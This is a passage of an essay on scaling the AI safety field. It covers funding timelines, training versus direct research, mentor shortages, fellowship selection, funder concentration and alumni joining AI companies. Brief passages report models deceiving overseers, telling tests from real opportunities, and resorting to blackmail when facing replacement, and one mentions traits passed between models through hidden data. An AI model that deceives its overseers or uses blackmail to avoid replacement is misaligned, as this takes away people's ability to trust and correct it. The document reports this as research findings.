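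Trammell's main result is that when two funders differ in patience, the impatient one, in the simplest settings, pays for everything at first and the patient one takes over later. The impatient funder also benefits from moving first, because it can spend heavily early on and leave the later years to the other. Similarly, AI safety funders who expect a long wait could save their money while others spend. But spending in Trammell's model buys only an immediate benefit, whereas training is itself an investment because its effects last. With a four-year deadline, half-year training produces 66 per cent more research in the illustrative model than working alone, while money invested at 5 per cent a year grows by only 22 per cent over the same period.

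### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would change the value of trained people. The 2026 evidence is mostly about coding and AI research in general. AI Futures Project reported in August that surveys of Anthropic's staff put the coding speed-up at 1.25 times with a model from September 2025 and four times with one from 2026. The first survey covered only heavy users, and employees may overestimate the effect. METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. The size of the speed-up is therefore very uncertain, but anyone who runs alignment experiments can use the same coding help.

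Choosing which experiments to run is harder to automate. According to Halstead, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matches expert humans in this "research taste" on tasks where the answer can be checked. If the result holds up, AI will soon compete with experienced researchers as well as beginners. But alignment is a difficult case because nobody can fully check in advance whether a safety method will work on a more capable system. Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that such systems might deceive the people who oversee them or learn to tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. An AI that does alignment research could do the same, so relying on it to check its own work would be risky.

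Automation could make training much less worthwhile if it replaces the work newcomers do. If AI takes over the coding and routine experiments that make up most of a new fellow's work, and the fellow's relative productivity falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold for half-year training doubles to about 2.2 years. For a three-year course whose graduates have the same relative productivity, the threshold is 13 years.

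But if AI multiplies what trained people can do, training becomes more valuable, because the years after training count for more. Suppose the deadline is four years away and AI makes every researcher four times as productive in the final year. Someone who works alone produces seven years' worth of research at today's productivity, while the group that spent three years training produces ten. Without AI, the person working alone would have produced four years' worth and the group 2.5.

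Which effect is larger depends on the skills people have. Short courses can teach newcomers to run standard experiments, but AI is likely to take over that work early. Judging whether an AI's safety research is sound probably requires more experience, and there will be too few people who have it if AI produces research faster than they can check it. At least on short timelines, this favours recruiting experienced scientists from neighbouring fields over training beginners. Halstead also thinks it plausible that AI's weaknesses in reasoning reliably and following human intentions will delay the Automated Coder. That would leave more time for training and make alignment research more useful to companies.

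Automation is also a better reason to save money than investment returns. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) considers what happens when the cost of a public good changes over time. If AI makes safety research much cheaper in 2028, a dollar saved until then could buy more of it than a dollar spent in 2026. Saving everything would still be a mistake, because someone has to know which questions to give the AI and how to check its answers.

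### A portfolio over several timelines

Given the disagreement over dates, Ord recommends preparing for several of them. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to hedge against early AI by giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify. He thinks people already working on AI risk do this strongly, and may even be betting on early arrival, so he advises them to include more work that needs five years or longer.

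Splitting experienced researchers between training and research avoids the worst outcome but lowers the average output. With the two equally likely deadlines used earlier, a field that puts half of them into the three-year training programme produces one year of research per person if the deadline is in two years and 17.25 years if it is in 12. The average is about nine years, compared with 11.25 from training alone, but the field no longer risks reaching the deadline with no research done. Splitting is better still if each extra researcher on a problem adds less than the one before.

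The field also has more money than its existing researchers can easily use. Dividing the $1.8 billion expected for 2026 among the roughly 860 people whom philanthropy supported in 2025 would give each about $2 million. Some of this could go to computing, but much of the rest would have to pay for new people. Experienced researchers' time is much scarcer than money, and both research and training need it. A sensible portfolio would therefore keep most experienced researchers doing research, with perhaps a day a week for mentoring, and spend heavily on bringing in people who already have research skills. It would also pay for some doctorates, mainly for students who couldn't yet do useful safety research and whose supervisors would give up little time.

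On this reasoning, short timelines justify quickly recruiting people who can contribute within months, provided that this doesn't seriously damage the quality or independence of the work. They don't justify expanding every kind of training, because most of it would come too late to help if the deadline were 2027. The growth before 2026 needs a different justification, since Open Philanthropy's 20-year forecast in 2016 was hardly a short timeline. In the illustrative model, a researcher who spent three years training newcomers, starting in 2016, would have helped produce 17.5 years of research by 2026, compared with ten years if they had worked alone.

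The deadline may also move. Each year of delay adds one year of research by someone working alone, but 2.5 years by the group from the slow programme once its training is complete. Slowing AI development and training more researchers therefore make each other more valuable, and a funder who thinks a slowdown is likely has more reason to pay for doctorates.

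## What fast growth costs a young field

Recruiting people quickly helps only if their work is sound and they feel free to disagree with those who train and pay them. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, has listed three common criticisms of growing the field too fast. Training programmes may produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs, train people who go on to make AI more capable, and fill the field with newcomers who are naive or defer too much to their mentors. MATS, which has an interest in growth, called these concerns real and important. Two other concerns are dependence on a single funder and hostility from neighbouring sciences. Some of these costs are already visible, but many are still predictions.

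### Too few mentors for the newcomers

A field that grows quickly is bound to be inexperienced. If it grows by a fraction *r* every year, all its recruits are beginners and nobody leaves, the share of members with at least *k* years' experience is

(1 + *r*)^−k

In a field that grows 5 per cent a year, 78 per cent of members have at least five years' experience. At AI safety's likely rate of 25 to 35 per cent, only 22 to 33 per cent do. By McAleese's count of 1,100 people in the field, that is about 250 to 360 experienced people for the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected in 2026. If fellowships last three months on average, each experienced person would have one to three fellows at a time. That would be manageable if they all mentored, but many don't, and graduates of the fellowships still need supervision once they have jobs.

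Employers say they lack people to supervise junior researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality drops. Organisations therefore look for people who need little guidance, and they trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust publications or interviews. A three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, also found senior researchers scarce, though it relied partly on the same interviews.

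The fellowships have become much harder to get into. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by Ryan Kidd, who runs the programme. In summer 2026 about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places, and many other fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent. But a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that mentors are scarce, because the rate also falls when more people apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

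MATS now has more mentors per fellow than it did in 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors, or more than four fellows per mentor. The ratio was about three to one in the winter programme of 2023–24, and *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The programme accepted only 27 per cent of the people who applied to mentor in winter 2026, so there is no shortage of volunteers. The shortage seems to be of people the selection committee considers good enough, and of senior staff who can supervise graduates for years afterwards.

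Most MATS graduates appear to stay in the field. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 49 per cent of respondents were working or interning on alignment and 29 per cent were researching it independently. Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, so the true total could be anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent. MATS now says that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field. An earlier figure, for those who attended before 2025, was 80 per cent, but the difference may only mean that recent graduates are still looking for work. Less selective programmes probably place fewer people. Some fellows also go on to further training. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had moved directly between MATS and another research fellowship, SPAR.

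The older fields managed with few teachers. After three years, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics had nearly three graduate students for every full-time scholar, more than twice as many as each MATS mentor has now. Those scholars could teach as part of their regular job, whereas MATS mentors usually work elsewhere. The alumni in the 2024 survey benefited least from mentors who had very little time or less mentoring experience.

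Defenders of growth can fairly answer that today's shortage results from slow growth in the past. If the field had trained more people between 2016 and 2020, many of them would be mentors now. AI may also worsen the shortage however fast the field grows. The managers MATS interviewed found that senior engineers benefit more from AI coding tools, because juniors often don't notice when generated code is badly designed. The managers expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years.

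### Early agreement on a few research agendas

Newcomers usually work on whatever their mentors already study, and employers in a hurry want people who can join existing projects. MATS interviewed technical employers and found the most demand for "Iterators", its name for researchers who quickly run experiments within an established agenda. There was less demand for "Connectors", who create new lines of research. At one point 44 per cent of MATS fellows worked on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and 18 per cent on evaluations and demonstrations.

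Several commenters on *AI safety undervalues founders* made this complaint. One mentor looked at the fellows' posters and found most of the projects shallow, though he granted that deep work is hard to finish in three months. He had spent his own 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking, and had written only a few blog posts, but he believed it had helped him later. Fellows today have good reason to choose projects that future employers can easily judge. Another critic accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, that a committee of experts had advised on the decision, and that choosing such a committee always introduces some bias. He thought the share of Connectors had fallen while their number had grown.

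These are a few people's impressions, and nobody seems to have measured whether the range of research agendas has narrowed. Kidd's essay lists at least eight that he thinks could absorb more researchers. The claim that early agreement will harm the field is therefore still a prediction.

When demand for a young field's ideas grows faster than the supply, the first framework available can become the standard, as happened in bioethics. American medical schools began to require ethics courses in the 1970s and early 1980s, when there were hardly any textbooks because there had been no market for them. Instructors turned to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. According to Baker's history, which Muehlhauser quotes, a generation of students and ethics committees learned to think in terms of autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

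Mistakes can also persist in fields that grow slowly. From 1903 to the 1970s, the American Medical Association left ethical judgements to each doctor's conscience, and the profession had decades to reconsider before outsiders took over the subject. Agreement can also be useful, as when Weaver dropped his sidelines and concentrated on one theme. Some of the concentration in AI safety probably comes from the subject itself, because researchers can test interpretability ideas on existing models but can't yet test many theories about far more capable ones.

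### Weak review and work that dates quickly

Reviewing research also takes experienced people, so a field short of mentors is likely to be short of reviewers. In the 2024 alumni survey, 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum that doesn't require formal review. Readers often correct such posts, as they did when McAleese listed one organisation twice, but this depends on who reads them. More safety research now goes through conference review. MATS counts more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations in four years, though citations measure attention better than correctness.

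Selecting fellows is another form of quality control, and it has become partly automated. In summer 2026, a language model screened the applications to MATS and scored those that passed. Only about 600 of the 2,200 applicants reached the mentors. For experimental research, research skills made up 50 per cent of the score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Applicants had described their motivation at the first stage, but the score had no separate component for understanding the risks of AI.

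Whether fellows have become better or worse depends partly on which of these qualities one values. A commenter on Kidd's essay who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, thought the typical fellow had become steadily weaker. He claimed that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed and said that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. He agreed that mentors increasingly wanted machine learning skill and cared less about strategy. Someone who attended the fourth and eighth programmes thought average quality had slipped slightly, although the fourth had more very weak participants.

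Kidd also cited the falling acceptance rate. His critic answered that a prestigious programme attracts people who learn to imitate what the selectors want, so a lower rate may mean only that the selectors' job is harder. That seems right, and settling the dispute would require comparing the later work of fellows from different years.

AI safety work also goes out of date quickly. Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that the fullest public account of hiring needs in AI governance was from 2023 and might no longer be accurate. But the main cause is AI progress, and the results of a field of 50 people would go out of date just as fast. Slower and stricter review would help reduce errors, but it would delay some findings until the models they describe were no longer in use.

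### Publicity and hostile neighbours

Muehlhauser gives two examples of fields that grew unusually slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Companies have preserved only about 250 people since cryonics began in the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology has had advocates since the mid-1980s, but the American government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded the field's founder, Eric Drexler. It favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

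In both cases, the new field won publicity before it had much technical work to show. The established scientists whom advocates had disparaged resented this, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The new fields most needed recruits from this same group of scientists.

Some cryobiologists tried to keep cryonicists out of the field. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They changed the rules of their professional societies to bar new members who supported cryonics. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own.

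Muehlhauser is very uncertain how much difference any of this made. Reviving the frozen dead and building machines that assemble objects atom by atom may be infeasible, and that alone could explain the slow growth. The two cases are better evidence of how a quarrel can start than of how much harm it does.

AI safety began somewhat similarly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concentrated on public outreach until 2013, when the field had few technical results. From 2015, though, much of the new money paid for research, and the neighbouring discipline of machine learning did not exclude the new field. Machine learning conferences accept safety papers, and the largest AI companies employ safety researchers. This may be partly luck, because arguments about hypothetical systems became easier to take seriously once real models had, as Coefficient Giving notes, tried to blackmail their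 designers in artificial tests.

AI safety has mostly avoided the path of cryonics, but it could still provoke a similar reaction. Policy and advocacy staff have increased much faster than technical staff since 2022, and public campaigns could in future antagonise machine learning researchers if they disparage those researchers' work. At present, acceptance by the machine learning field may be a bigger problem than hostility from it, because the companies that hire safety researchers also build the systems those researchers worry about.

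### Dependence on one funder

A field can grow very quickly when one rich donor funds it, because its founders need to persuade only that donor. The donor's mistakes then affect the whole field, and new groups rarely have financial reserves.

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a concentrated share of the field's money and that it was slow to recognise that AI progress had made technical safety work more worthwhile. It was glad that a smaller fund had been active in the area before it increased its own spending. It also says that it can typically offer other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants made by Good Ventures, its main source of money, partly because Good Ventures declines some grants, such as those to certain conservative policy groups. The estimate comes from an appeal for new donors, so it deserves some caution, but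 it suggests that one donor's limits leave good work unfunded.

The clearest documented harm came from FTX's collapse in November 2022. The staff of its Future Fund resigned within days and warned that many promised grants would probably not be paid. Recipients could lose future instalments and have to return money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money rightly belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Groups with a second funder were safer. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, had received $6.6 million from the Future Fund in July 2022, but Open Philanthropy also gave it $10.7 million that year and $5.3 million in 2023.

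The field as a whole recovered quickly, though particular grantees bore most of the damage. Philanthropic commitments fell by roughly a quarter to a third in 2023, but founders started 16 new institutions that year, up from 11 the year before. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, the harm would probably be far greater, because no donor of similar size could take over as Open Philanthropy did in 2022.

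Earlier fields also relied on a few patrons, and the Memorial deliberately gave most of its social science money to a small number of institutions. Social science and molecular biology still succeeded, but most of their researchers worked at universities, which had other income.

A small group of funders can also correct its mistakes quickly, because it is much easier to persuade than thousands of small donors. Conservative American foundations had paid for public-interest law firms organised by region. These firms depended on local businessmen who dropped their principles when they conflicted with profits. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised this strategy in a report for one of the foundations. Muehlhauser, drawing on a history by Steven Teles, writes that by the 1990s many of the foundations had moved their money to organisations that followed Horowitz's advice.

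### Trained people who join AI companies

Training in AI safety teaches many of the skills that AI companies want, and these companies can pay far more than nonprofits. Graduates who join them may work directly on capabilities, or research to make AI more powerful. Safety research can also help a company grow by making its products more useful.

Few MATS alumni seem to move directly into capabilities work. One of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey worked on capabilities, and so did two more who replied later, making three of 74, or about 4 per cent. MATS reports that one of the three was on a team that trains new models at Anthropic, another combined such work with alignment work there, and the third helped safety-related start-ups. Kidd estimates that about 2 per cent of all alumni work on capabilities at leading companies, while 22 per cent work on safety at for-profit companies.

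These shares allow a rough test. If 75 per cent of alumni do useful safety work and 2 per cent do harmful work, each person in the second group would have to undo the work of about 38 in the first for the programme to do more harm than good. If safety work at for-profit companies is just as harmful, 53 per cent of alumni help and 24 per cent do harm, and that number falls to just over two. The result therefore depends mainly on whether safety work inside companies reduces risk.

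Critics and defenders of this work disagreed about practice tasks for training models, and neither side had measurements. One of Kidd's critics expected most tasks sold as safety work to make models generally more capable. For instance, a company might teach a model to navigate Wikipedia and call this safety because it reduces false statements. A defender thought that training models to lie less would make deliberate deception easier to detect, because monitors today face so many ordinary lies. He conceded that such training might also make AI companies look more competent than they are and prevent some useful warnings.

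Companies also publish safety findings that are unfavourable to their products. Research fellows at Anthropic studied how models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when facing replacement or conflicting goals. Others showed that one model can pass a trait, even a harmful one, to another through apparently unrelated data.

Recruitment can backfire in individual cases. Someone who helped recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020 recalled that his most obvious success was someone who left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI. This is one anecdote, and many people who join AI companies today would have done so without any safety training.

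The patrons of area studies wanted graduates to work for outside employers, above all the government, and considered it a success when they did. Safety researchers who join AI companies may likewise have more influence there than anywhere else. But unlike those employers, AI companies are also developing the technology whose risks the researchers study, and they can decide what the researchers publish.

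### Which costs need a different design

If a field keeps growing at the same rate, its share of experienced people stays the same every year, so waiting does not fix the shortage. Slower growth would raise that share. At 30 per cent growth a year, 27 per cent of members have five years' experience. If recruitment then stopped for three years and nobody left, the share would rise to 59 per cent, but the field would lose three years of newcomers.

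Hiring senior people from other fields would work faster. If one recruit in five arrived with enough relevant experience to supervise others, the experienced share would be about 42 per cent without any slowdown in growth. Some managers also suggested standard written evaluations from mentors and four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Both would reduce hiring mistakes, but the people hired would still need supervisors.

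Researchers would correct some errors over time if they went back to check old results, but fellowships give them little reason to do so. Funders could pay for replication and for outside reviews of whole research agendas, much as Horowitz reviewed a legal strategy. Kidd supports an independent evaluator of AI safety programmes but warns that it would need rare expertise. The evaluator's hardest problem would be that nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of human extinction, and results that are easier to measure may be misleading.

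AI safety has depended on one funder for most of its first decade, so time alone is a poor remedy. Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving, a dollar from another donor can let these grantees accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. New donors also need their own staff to judge proposals, because a donor who relies on existing grantmakers for advice would add money but little independent judgement. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at only a few dozen. If there are 50, the $1.8 billion expected in 2026 comes to $36 million each.

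Slower growth would do little to keep researchers out of AI companies, since the companies would still offer high pay and access to their most capable models. Funders can pay for computing and more secure senior jobs elsewhere. Access is harder for them to provide, because some safety work depends on the companies' production systems, which outsiders can study only if the companies agree or governments require it.
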